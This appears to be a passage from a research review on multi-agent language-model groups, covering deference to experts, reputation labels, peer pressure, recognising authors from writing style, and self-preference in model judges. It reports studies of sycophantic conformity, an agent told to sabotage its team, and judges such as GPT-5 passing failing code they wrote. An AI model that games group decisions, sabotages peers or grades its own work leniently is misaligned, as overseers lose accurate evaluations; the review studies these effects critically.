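Four experts did about as well as one, so discussion by itself did little harm. Adding three uninformed agents made the results worse, and naming the expert produced a clear improvement only in the student election. In a transcript from the moon task, the expert explains why a heating unit should not move up the list, and another agent replies by proposing eighth place as a compromise. Teams that made more such compromises had larger errors, with correlations of 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on the election. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a compromise with an uninformed agent usually moves the ranking away from the expert's.

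These teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small, old models. They could be made to defer to the expert: on the moon task, an automated prompt search arrived at the instruction to "copy the expert exactly", which cut the error from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert working alone had an error of 13.6.

One advantage of persistent averaging is that it protects a team against sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's results barely got worse. They did not present the saboteur as the expert, however. A team that had learned to copy whichever member is labeled the expert would presumably lose this protection.

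### False and misleading records

A false label can influence agents because they usually can't check it. Batra and colleagues showed three small models the same peer message with different invented descriptions of its author. Changing a "poor" track record to a "strong" one multiplied the odds of choosing the peer's answer by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Changing an ordinary member of the public to a tenured professor multiplied those odds by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, respectively. All three models trusted a professor with a poor record less than a peer with no description.

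Under log-odds weighting, raising a peer's accuracy from 60% to 90% should multiply the odds by six. Gemma's reaction is close to that and the other two models' reactions are far smaller, though "strong" and "poor" don't correspond to exact percentages. The experiment measures how much a description sways a model, but not whether the answer improves.

*Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) measured a different trait, sycophancy, which here means accepting a user's wrong claim against the model's own judgement. Six Qwen and Llama models discussed whether a user's answer was correct. Rating each peer on a four-step scale from least to very sycophantic raised the majority's accuracy by 10.5 points, and these ratings outperformed random ones. But the user was wrong every time, so an agent that always answered "incorrect" would have scored perfectly, and any warning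 about sycophancy may have pushed agents toward that answer. Model names also stayed visible, so the result doesn't show how the ratings would work without the names.

In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) gave models a history of quiz rounds with simulated peers and varied each peer's "trust level" from 0% to 100%. This was the share of past rounds in which the peer had agreed with the tested model, whether or not either was right, so even an accurate record didn't show how often the peer was right. A peer that always agrees adds no information when it agrees again. The models typically lost more correct answers to peer influence than they gained, but the design made losses more likely. On average, two thirds of the peers gave a wrong answer when the model was right, while only one third gave the right answer when the model was wrong.

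A lone expert also has to compete with a majority. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a model gave in to a wrong answer 35.75% of the time when it read several anonymous opinions, and 81.0% of the time when the opinions were followed by a statement that they agreed. With named speakers and the same kind of statement, the rate was 75.75%. The names carried no record of accuracy, so a well-documented expert might fare better. Hao and colleagues found that telling agents to resist their peers in general suppressed helpful and harmful changes alike, with no detectable gain in accuracy, so it is not a good substitute for knowing which peers to trust.

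### Consulting the right agent without adopting its answer

Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, used records that agents had earned through their earlier answers. Six agents each received one passage of text, and only two of the passages helped to answer the question. In each of three rounds, every agent read one other agent's answer and revised its own. Over 40 questions, a selection program used the answer key to learn which agents' answers had been useful to which other agents. For the next 40 questions, it either kept those records or started afresh.

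With the records, agents consulted another holder of useful evidence more often, by 4.9 percentage points on Qwen3-32B and 4.1 on Gemma-4-31B. Final answers were scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct ones, and the scores changed by −1.3 points on Qwen (95% interval −3.2 to 0.6) and +0.2 points on Gemma (−0.6 to 1.0). The change in whom agents consulted would do little if they ignored what they read, and when a Qwen agent's answer differed from the one it had consulted, its revision matched the consulted answer only about a quarter of the time. Assigning the records to the wrong peers also had no detectable effect on accuracy, though about a third of the evidence holders' records still went to an evidence holder.

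Chu and colleagues also showed the language model each peer's past results and let it choose whom to read. On Qwen, this method scored 25.2, below both the selection program (29.3) and random choice (27.3). On Gemma, it scored between the two, and the agents hardly ever changed whom they read. Evidently, a model that is shown good statistics won't necessarily weigh them well.

### Scores, weights or names

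These results concern three ways of using reliability, all of which work less well when an agent is good at some questions and bad at others. Suppose the 90% agent is right on 98% of biology questions and 50% of physics questions, with five biology questions for every physics question. On physics, the group would be right 50% of the time if it copied that agent, and 60% of the time if that agent and the two 60% agents voted equally.

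An operator can show agents a measured score without a name, such as "right on 90% of similar questions". This requires test questions with known answers. Without them, scores that agents give each other may be a rough substitute. Margalit and colleagues found that such scores had a 0.87 correlation with accuracy on school arithmetic, though most of the models in that test scored near the top. If the 90% came from arithmetic questions, agents would still see it when answering a physics question, and would do worse the more they trusted it. Separate scores for each subject would help if each subject had enough test questions. A score can also identify an agent if no other agent has the same one, so broad bands are safer than exact figures.

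Alternatively, the orchestrator can weight the votes itself without telling the agents which member is the expert, as long as it knows their accuracies and how much their errors overlap. It can then apply the log-odds rule exactly, and the agents see no labels that could divide them. It should use the answers given before discussion, because the accuracies were measured on agents working alone, and after a debate three agents' votes can be worth little more than one independent vote.

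In the model of *Beyond Majority Voting*, fixed weights remain optimal if a harder question shrinks every agent's weight by the same factor. They fail when agents have different specialities, because the program would let the biology expert overrule everyone on physics. The program also can't use an argument to detect that the expert has misread the question. Old weights can do harm too. When Chu and colleagues moved the useful passages to other agents, the saved records lowered the final score by 1.5 points (0.2 to 2.8), though their planned comparison with unchanged roles was inconclusive.

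Revealing full identities requires no measurements, but agents then need accurate beliefs about each model, and their training data can't cover models released later. In principle, an agent that sees names could follow a model on biology and ignore it on physics. The election held by Tian and colleagues gives little reason to expect this, because GPT-5 won more often when names were shown, although two of its rivals were slightly more accurate. Showing names also brings back self-preference and factions.

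For questions with checkable answers, weighting the initial votes by subject looks like the best of these options, but it should have to beat the simpler method of sending each question to the best agent for its subject. If three agents are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the two methods always give the same answer, and the simpler one needs only one agent.

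## Recognising an author from writing style

Even if an operator removes every name from a group's messages, their wording may show which model wrote them. How much it shows depends on the reader. A classifier, a program trained here on thousands of texts with known authors, can detect patterns too faint for a person to describe. A language model asked whether it wrote a text has not had that training and must rely on whatever it has learned about itself. An agent in a discussion has to identify its partner from a few messages. Researchers have tested all three abilities, with scores ranging from nearly perfect to no better than guessing.

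### What a trained classifier can tell

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models of 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. All five answered the same prompts, so the topic could not reveal which model wrote a response. A classifier trained on 10,000 responses from each model identified the correct author for 97.1% of the rest, compared with 20% expected from guessing. With only two candidate models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%, depending on the pair.

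To find out which features carry the signal, Sun and colleagues altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The full response | 97.1 |
| The words without punctuation or layout | 95.1 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 |
| The layout alone, with a placeholder for the text | 73.1 |
| The letters in random order | 39.1 |
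| A paraphrase | 91.4 |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8 |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1 |

Most of the signal that identifies a model is in its choice of words. GPT-4o often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on" and used "the" and "and" less than the other models. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and pairs of words still reached 85.5% accuracy. Layout also helps, because GPT-4o often used headings and bold type, while Claude mostly used plain lists.

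Very little text is needed to recognise which model wrote a response. The first token alone gave an accuracy of around 50%, since a response that starts with "Certainly" probably comes from GPT-4o, and accuracy stopped improving much after about 256 tokens. Telling the models how to write lowered accuracy only slightly. With four small open models, it fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when they were told to write a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they were told to write plain text without formatting.

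The classifier is less accurate on closely related models. It identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written a text in 59.8% of cases, against 25% by chance. It could barely distinguish texts that a single model had produced under different sampling settings, with accuracies of 50.0% to 59.6% against 50% by chance. An agent can therefore use style to tell which answer is its own in a mixed group, like the one in which GPT-5, Gemini, Grok and Claude held an election, but not in a debate among copies of one model with the same persona.

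A classifier is also limited to the models in its training data. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. Training on the same data can make models harder to distinguish. Accuracy at telling two base models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing gives 50%) after both were trained on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. The tested models are two years old, so accuracy for current ones could be higher or lower.

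### What survives rewriting

If wording reveals who wrote a message, one remedy is to have a single model rewrite every message before the group reads it. Sun and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini. The classifier kept more than nine tenths of its margin over chance after paraphrasing or translation, and about half after summarising.

GPT-4o mini chose the words in all of these versions, so much of the remaining differences between authors must have come from the content: which points an author includes, in what order and in how much detail. When Sun and colleagues had a language model describe the differences, it characterised ChatGPT's responses as long and rich in background and Claude's as brief and direct. Paraphrasing a response without changing its meaning also preserves such habits.

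These figures measure how much information about the author is left in the text. Most readers could use less of it than the classifiers, which had each trained on thousands of rewritten responses. An agent that knows GPT-4o only by its "certainly" would lose that clue in a paraphrase and have no chance to learn the subtler ones. The prompts were also open-ended, which left a lot of room to choose what to say. Two correct solutions to the same arithmetic problem have less room to differ, so rewriting would probably hide their authors better.

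Summaries hide the most of an author's style, but they also leave out the most content. Agents making a group decision need the individual steps of an argument to find a mistake in it, and a summary may drop the step that is wrong. A rewriting model can also introduce mistakes, so an operator would have to check that a paraphrase still reaches the same answer by the same reasoning.

### Two early experiments that disagreed

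In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether language models can recognise their own writing. They defined self-recognition as the ability to distinguish one's own outputs from those of people or other models, and did not claim that the model has a notion of itself. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then read pairs of summaries and had to pick the one in each pair that it had written.

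When shown its own summary alongside another, GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time. That figure includes pairs in which a person wrote the other summary, and all three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. When the models were shown a single summary and asked whether it was theirs, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it rarely identified any text as its own, even when it was.

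The models' answers also depended heavily on the order of the two summaries. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped them, GPT-4 reversed its answer in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%, averaged across the recognition questions and similar ones about quality. The researchers averaged each model's confidence over both orders, which cancels its preference for one position but leaves little signal from a model as inconsistent as Llama 2.

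Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, reached a more sceptical conclusion with a test modelled on banks' security questions. Ten models each wrote questions whose answers should help them recognise themselves, such as a request to invent an entity and describe three of its powers. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer, then asked each model to pick out its own answer from a set that included one, two or four others.

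Some models did well at identifying their own answers, but Davidson and colleagues concluded that models pick the answer they consider best, whoever wrote it. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's in 88% of cases, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's in only 30%. A model that couldn't tell the two texts apart would score about 50%, so GPT-3.5 evidently could, but it usually claimed Opus's answer as its own. Weaker models generally attributed stronger models' answers to themselves, and models made much the same choices when asked which answer was better instead of which was theirs.

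Answer quality only partly explained why models recognised their own answers. Opus identified its own answer 62% of the time when the answer had no preamble and 82% when it had one. For Llama 3 70B, which often complimented the user on the question, the figures were 67% and 80%. Both models remained above chance without such openings, though less clearly. Deleting opening remarks before agents read one another's answers would be a simple precaution, but it would not remove every clue to authorship.

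### More options, lower scores

A score of 50% means nothing until one knows how many options there were. To compare tests of different sizes, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives each text a score and picks the highest. The scores of other models' texts vary around 0 and those of its own text around $X$, both with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of picking its own text out of $n$ is then

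$$P_n = \int \varphi(z - X)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With $X = 1$, the model finds its own text 76% of the time among two, 63% among three and 49% among five. The ability is the same in each case, and only the number of competitors has changed.

When Davidson and colleagues converted their results to the two-text scale in this way, most models scored about the same in all three versions of the test. With more options, GPT-4 and Mixtral did worse than the formula predicts, while Opus and Llama 3 70B did better. Preferences for answers in certain positions could be part of the reason. Gemini 1.0 Pro had no preferred position with two answers but strongly preferred the last of three or five. Longer answers strengthened position preferences in the models that had them.

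### Ten models and one text

A year later, *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all the texts one at a time and was asked whether it had written the text and, separately, which of the ten models had.

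On the yes/no question, the average accuracy was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones. Bai and colleagues compare this with 90%, the score of a model that always answers "no", because nine texts in ten come from other models. Falling short of 90% is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. A model that claimed 80% of its own texts and only 20% of the others would plainly recognise its writing, yet its accuracy would be

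$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.80.$$

A better measure is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of its own texts that the model claims):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The model in the example would have an F1 of 0.44, and one that always answers "yes" would have 0.18. All ten models scored below 0.30. These scores rule out strong recognition in this test, but a model with a slight ability could still score this low.

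Most models kept to one answer. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed to have written a text, while GLM claimed nearly half of them. GPT-5's reasoning in one case was that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". This is a policy about when to claim a text, and it shows little about whether GPT-5 could recognise its own writing. Bai and colleagues also mention that developers may have trained commercial models not to claim texts.

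When choosing from ten names, the models identified the author correctly in about 10–11% of cases, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the long texts, 97.7% of the guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. This preference alone doesn't explain the low accuracy, because a reader who correctly identified every text by those models and guessed among them for the rest would still score 40%. With equal numbers of texts from each author, guesses unrelated to the text would be right 10% of the time on average, even if they favoured some names. GPT-4.1 always named itself as the author of its own texts, but this doesn't show that it recognised its style, because models named GPT-4.1 very often whoever the author was.

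In explaining their guesses, the models associated good writing with GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini, and took suffixes such as "mini" and "flash" as signs of lower quality. In one case, GPT-5 dismissed its own name because "gpt-5 isn't released yet". In another, it attributed a text to Claude because Claude often writes "not merely X but Y". The text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the study.

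The models were less accurate on longer texts, even though these should contain more clues, as they did for the classifiers of Sun and colleagues. Part of the reason is that Gemini claimed to have written far more of the long texts than of the short ones.

### Why the results conflict

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the disagreement by giving 21 models from seven developers, the newest dating from 2025, the same texts in different test formats. In one format, a model sees two answers and picks its own. In another, it sees one answer and says whether it is the author. Scores in this second format weight the model's own texts and others' texts equally, so always saying "no" earns exactly 50%.

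To account for quality, St. Amand and colleagues used Elo ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two models' answers, and fitted a line to the results for each format. With two texts to compare, a model with the same rating as its competitor picked its own text 60% of the time on average. Each 100-point advantage raised this by 15 percentage points, so the line gives 75% against a competitor 100 points weaker and 45% against one 100 points stronger. With a single text, the average at equal ratings was 54%, and each 100 points changed it by only 6 percentage points.

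The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the fitted accuracy in per cent against a competitor with an equal rating.

| Model | Two texts | One text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2 | 61.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.5 | 49.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0 | 45.9 |

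Qwen did best of these models when comparing two texts but appeared to be guessing when shown only one. A comparison gives the model twice as much text and lets it look for differences, whereas with a single text it must rely on some idea of its own writing. Accuracy also depended on the task. Qwen identified its own summaries of how-to articles about 95% of the time. In the single-text format, Claude Opus 4.1 recognised its own summaries and conversations well but did much worse with code.

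The results of Bai and colleagues are consistent with this. They used single texts, where most models are close to chance, and an average of 54% could easily look like complete failure on their measures. Panickssery and colleagues used pairs of texts, summaries and some human-written texts for comparison, all of which make recognition easier.

Even the high scores for pairs may not show recognition. People like the answers of two models with equal Arena ratings equally well on average, but a model may like its own style better than people do. If it then claimed whichever text it preferred, it would pick its own more often than chance without recognising it. When St. Amand and colleagues asked the models which text in a pair was better, the results correlated closely with those for authorship, with $R^2$ between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the type of text. The correlation was weaker for single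 texts (0.04 to 0.75), so the single-text scores of Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 are perhaps better evidence that they can recognise their own text.

Low-scoring models can also improve with training, because the text contains information that identifies its author. Panickssery and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90% by fine-tuning them on pairs of summaries from 500 articles. St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models on one test format, and the models generally improved on the other formats too.

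A language model may be able to recognise its own writing without having learned to report it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained a classifier on a model's internal activations while the model read news summaries, some its own and some by people, and found a usable signal of authorship in nearly all layers after the first. However, a model's activations represent the style of whatever it reads, so a separate classifier can learn to tell the summaries apart by style. The result therefore doesn't show that the model connects the style with its own identity.

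### Guessing who is on the other side

In a group, it may matter more whether agents recognise each other. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this interlocutor awareness. Nine models from five families answered maths problems, wrote code, summarised articles and commented on moral and political questions. The same or other models then read a single response and chose its author's model family from a list that included "Cannot Identify".

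Choi, Yang and colleagues report that models identify their own family reliably, many with an accuracy above 90%, and that GPT is the easiest family for others to recognise. This accuracy is measured only on texts that the family wrote, so a model that always names its own family scores 100%. The F1 score also accounts for texts wrongly attributed to the family. The table shows F1 scores for GPT and Claude models, along with the score for naming one family every time. The texts came from nine models, two each from GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama, and one from Mistral.

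| Guesser | GPT | Claude | DeepSeek | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Claude models | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Always naming this family | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The GPT models scored 0.34 for their own family, no better than if they had answered "GPT" every time, and their near-zero scores for the other families suggest that they did roughly that. The Claude models showed some ability to recognise authors. They scored above 0.40 for both GPT and Claude, compared with about 0.31 for each from guessing randomly between the two, and also identified some of Mistral's texts. They almost never recognised DeepSeek or Llama. Shuffling the order of the options hardly changed these scores, so a preference for the first option was not the cause.

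Claude 3.7 Sonnet was mostly unable to make finer distinctions, naming the exact version of four other models in between 0% and 26% of cases. The prompts may have made the task unnecessarily hard, because they restricted the guesser to features such as reasoning or word choice, and several instructed it to ignore formatting. Sun and colleagues' classifier named the author 73.1% of the time from formatting alone.

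Models identified an author correctly more often when it was released before the guessing model's training data ended (33.8%) than when it was released later (14.9%). Choi, Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that models learn each other's style from text on the internet. That is plausible, but the two figures come from different groups of models. Among the models with a known cut-off date, the older and smaller ones had no earlier author to identify, so the first figure comes only from the stronger models. Comparing the same models on earlier and later authors would be fairer.

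In a separate test, the guesser talked with its partner for up to three exchanges. It was instructed to gather clues without asking the partner which model it was. Most guessers improved with more exchanges, though GPT and Claude models did not do so consistently. Models with stronger reasoning did better than others from the same family.

The main measure in this test, pass@k, makes the guessers look better than they are. It gives the chance that at least one of $k$ conversations, drawn from the 20 held with each partner, ended in a correct guess. If $c$ of the 20 guesses were right,

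$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{20-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{20}{k}.$$

A model that is right in three of 20 conversations does slightly worse than guessing among the six listed families, yet its pass@10 is 89%. An agent in a group doesn't get ten attempts, and nobody tells it which attempt was right, so only pass@1, the ordinary success rate, applies. With 20 conversations per pair, a pass@1 of 15% has a standard error of eight percentage points.

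### From a test to a group decision

The amount of text that agents exchange limits how well they can recognise an author. A bare vote for option (B) has no wording or layout to judge by. Suppose an anonymous answer to one of the science questions from the election experiment is equally likely to have come from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Given their solo scores of 84.8% and 68.2%, a correct answer would raise the chance that it came from GPT-5 only from 50% to 55%. A wrong answer would raise the chance that it came from Claude to 68%. Voters can make these inferences only if they already know the correct answer. If both models would choose the same option, the vote doesn't help identify the author.

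A paragraph of argument reveals more about its author than a single vote does, because every word adds a little evidence, as the stylistic scores in the faction experiments also showed. An operator worried about style could therefore pass on only votes, but the agents would then lose arguments that might correct a mistake. A record of many votes under a persistent handle would still gradually reveal which model cast them, since models differ in which questions they get wrong.

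A model may recognise who wrote a text when asked, but not when working in a group. St. Amand and colleagues told the model that it had written one of two responses "in another conversation" and asked which one. Their prompt directs the model to look for its own writing and limits the search to two texts. An agent trying to solve a physics problem has no reason to consider who wrote the solution it is reading.

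The unlabelled groups in Del Giudice and colleagues' study did not split by model family, even though the families' messages differed in style. This is some evidence against bias based on writing style. But the agents were small models that usually could not name their own family, and they could still have slightly favoured familiar writing without forming factions.

Agents clearly respond to being told another agent's identity. Choi, Yang and colleagues had one model explain maths problems to another that saw only the explanation. Telling the explainer who the solver was raised the accuracy of weaker solvers by up to 10%, apparently because the explanations became more structured, but made hardly any difference to strong ones. To get the same benefit from writing style alone, the explainer would have to think of trying to identify the solver, and then do so correctly.

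Most of these tests use a fresh conversation, whereas an agent in a running discussion may still have its own earlier message in its history. It could then recognise the message by matching the wording. It might also recognise the message as one it meant to write, since *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can check a text against their earlier internal states to tell whether they had intended to write it. Anonymising the ballot prevents neither kind of recognition unless the operator also clears the history.

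An experimenter could test whether agents recognise their own model family without being asked to by running mixed groups without labels. In half of the groups, an outside model would paraphrase the messages, and the experimenter would check that each paraphrase kept the answer and the reasoning. If agents sided with their own family less often in the paraphrased groups, wording must have played a part. If they sided with it just as often, they could still be recognising it by what its models tend to say, which a paraphrase preserves.

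## Preference for one's own text after the labels are gone

A model that can't recognize its own writing may still rate it too highly because it favors that kind of text. Panickssery and colleagues define recognition and preference separately for this reason. Models' weak results on many recognition tests therefore don't show whether an anonymous ballot is fair.

### Telling bias from a better answer

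A judge may often choose its own answers because they are better, so only a preference for its own text over equally good text by others counts as self-preference. Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of answers. Each pair contains one answer by the judge and one by a competitor, and exactly one of the two is right.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer right | 80 pairs, chose own in 76 | 50 pairs, chose own in 45 |
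| Own answer wrong | 20 pairs, chose own in 2 | 50 pairs, chose own in 20 |
| Chose own overall | 78% | 65% |

Judge A has the higher win rate for its own answers, but it chose its own wrong answer in only 10% of the cases where it could, against 40% for judge B. Even the 40% need not be bias. If judge B also picks the wrong answer in 40% of pairs written by two other models, it is just bad at spotting mistakes. A judge shows evidence of bias when it misses more mistakes in its own text than in other models' text.

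Researchers can sometimes detect bias without an answer key. If one model prefers its own summaries to a rival's 70% of the time, and the rival prefers its own 60% of the time, the shares add up to 130%, so at least one must be wrong. Panickssery and colleagues found sums above 100% between the models they tested, although the sum doesn't show which model is biased.

### Judges marking their own mistakes

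*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures how often judges overlook known mistakes. In rubric-based evaluation, a judge reads a text and one criterion, such as "no commas", and says whether the text meets it. Twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families wrote the texts and judged them without author labels.

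Software can check every criterion in two of the three benchmarks. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions about form, and LiveCodeBench contributed 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. The third, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations, and its criteria require judgement, so the reference was a majority vote of five models, one from each family.

Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of criteria that author $G$'s texts fail but judge $J$ marks as met. The measure of self-preference is

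$$R(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over authors from other families}}.$$

A lenient judge has a high rate in both places, so comparing the two largely cancels out its leniency. The table shows these rates for six judges on LiveCodeBench, where a mistake means marking a program as passing a test it had failed.

| Judge | Own code | Other families' code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
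| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. A judge that rarely misses mistakes in other models' code has a very small denominator, so its ratio can be large even when the gap is not. Llama 4 Maverick has a much smaller ratio than GPT-oss-120B but a larger gap, 20 percentage points compared with 17. GPT-5's published interval, 16.6 to 24.6, is too narrow because its 337 failed tests come from programs for at most 177 problems, and a judge that wrongly passes a program on one test will probably do so on others.

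The other benchmarks gave smaller effects. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios exceeded 1, but few did so clearly. On HealthBench, six judges were more lenient with their own texts, four were stricter and two showed no clear difference. GPT-5 scored its own texts about 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would predict. These figures may be too low for some judges because the reference vote included a member of every family. Leaving the GPT family out of that vote raised GPT-oss-120B's ratio from 1.00 to 1.26.

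Models that write better code may make mistakes that are harder to see. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5's grading of its own code with its grading of one other model's code, using only tests that both models had failed. The ratio was still 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and one mistake may be much easier to see than the other.

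Shared misunderstanding could also produce a high ratio. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes a program, it may misread the problem in the same way when it marks the program, and so overlook the mistake even without a preference for its own text. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient with GPT-5's code (a ratio of 8.95) than with its own (5.97), which fits this explanation well. Recognising its own code can't explain that difference, though GPT-5's subtler mistakes might.

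### Length, familiarity and recognition

Pombal and colleagues tested three possible causes separately, including length. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own outputs to 5.32 for the longest. It rose slightly with length on HealthBench, but not on IFEval. Long programs give a judge more to check and may come from harder problems, so this result doesn't show that judges prefer length itself.

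For familiarity, they used perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model. If a text has $n$ tokens and the model gives token $k$ the probability $p_k$ after reading the ones before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right).$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. If this fully explained self-preference, the ratio should fall to 1 when a judge's own texts and other texts have the same perplexity for the judge.

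Among the most predictable quarter of texts, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Some preference remained on code, and hardly any elsewhere. The matching is rough, because a judge's own texts could still be more predictable than the others within that quarter. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own texts to be informative.

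In the recognition test, each judge also said whether it had written the text. The next table splits the judges' own outputs by that answer.

| Benchmark | Ratio when recognised | Ratio when not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Recognition alone does not explain the large difference on code. A judge that mistook its own program for someone else's should treat it like any other program, giving a ratio of about 1. The actual ratio was 0.72, so the judges were stricter than usual with these programs. They may have attributed bad-looking code to others and good-looking code to themselves, as models did in several of the recognition tests. A program that looked sound would then tend to be both identified as the judge's own and passed.

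The familiarity and recognition tests cover only the nine open-weight judges. They therefore say nothing about what causes the exceptionally high ratio of GPT-5.

### What fine-tuning can show about recognition

Panickssery and colleagues also tested whether recognition causes preference by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their recognition scores.

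Training could have changed the models in other ways, so the researchers also trained versions on unrelated tasks, including judging length, counting vowels and giving random answers. These versions fell on the same line. Training could also have improved the summaries, making them both easier to recognise and more attractive. But when judges compared summaries from before and after training, the new ones received an average preference of 0.46, where 0.5 means no difference.

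This is better evidence than a comparison of existing models, because the experimenters chose which ability to train. But the two questions have nearly the same format. In both, the model reads two summaries of an article and answers with the number of one. A model trained to answer with the number of its own summary might keep doing so when asked which is better. The experiment also can't show that untrained models rely on recognition. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation does not prove the causal claim, and that proving it would require tools for tracing what happens inside a model.

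### How much of the favouritism is quality?

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers usually rely on human opinion. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations in which people had voted between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (94.5%), and in 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other answer (42.4%). The difference between these rates gave GPT-4 a bias score of 0.52, the highest among the eight models.

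Human error could produce such a gap by itself. Suppose people choose the worse answer 10% of the time, whoever wrote it. Since they preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, it must have been better in about 97%. They would have been wrong in most of the 278 pairs that GPT-4 lost. A perfect judge would agree with them in only 22% of those pairs and get a bias score of 0.78, higher than GPT-4's. GPT-4 may well be biased, but the score can't show this unless the human votes are very reliable.

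Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, allowed for judges that are stricter or more lenient than people. Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged all the answers on qualities such as completeness and correctness, and three trained annotators did the same. In simplified form, their statistical model is

$$\text{score} = a_j + b_j h + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_f\,[\text{relative's answer}],$$

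where $h$ is the average human score, $a_j$ is judge $j$'s leniency and $b_j$ is how closely it follows the human scores. The bonus $\gamma_j$ applies only to the judge's own answers, and $\lambda_f$ only to those by other models in its family.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no such family preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The inflation was small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and a shift of about 0.02 could close the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

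The results hardly changed when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length or replaced the human scores with those of models from other families. Noise in the human scores remains a problem, since the annotators agreed only modestly after correction for chance. If $h$ measures quality imprecisely, $\gamma_j$ can include a good model's real advantage.

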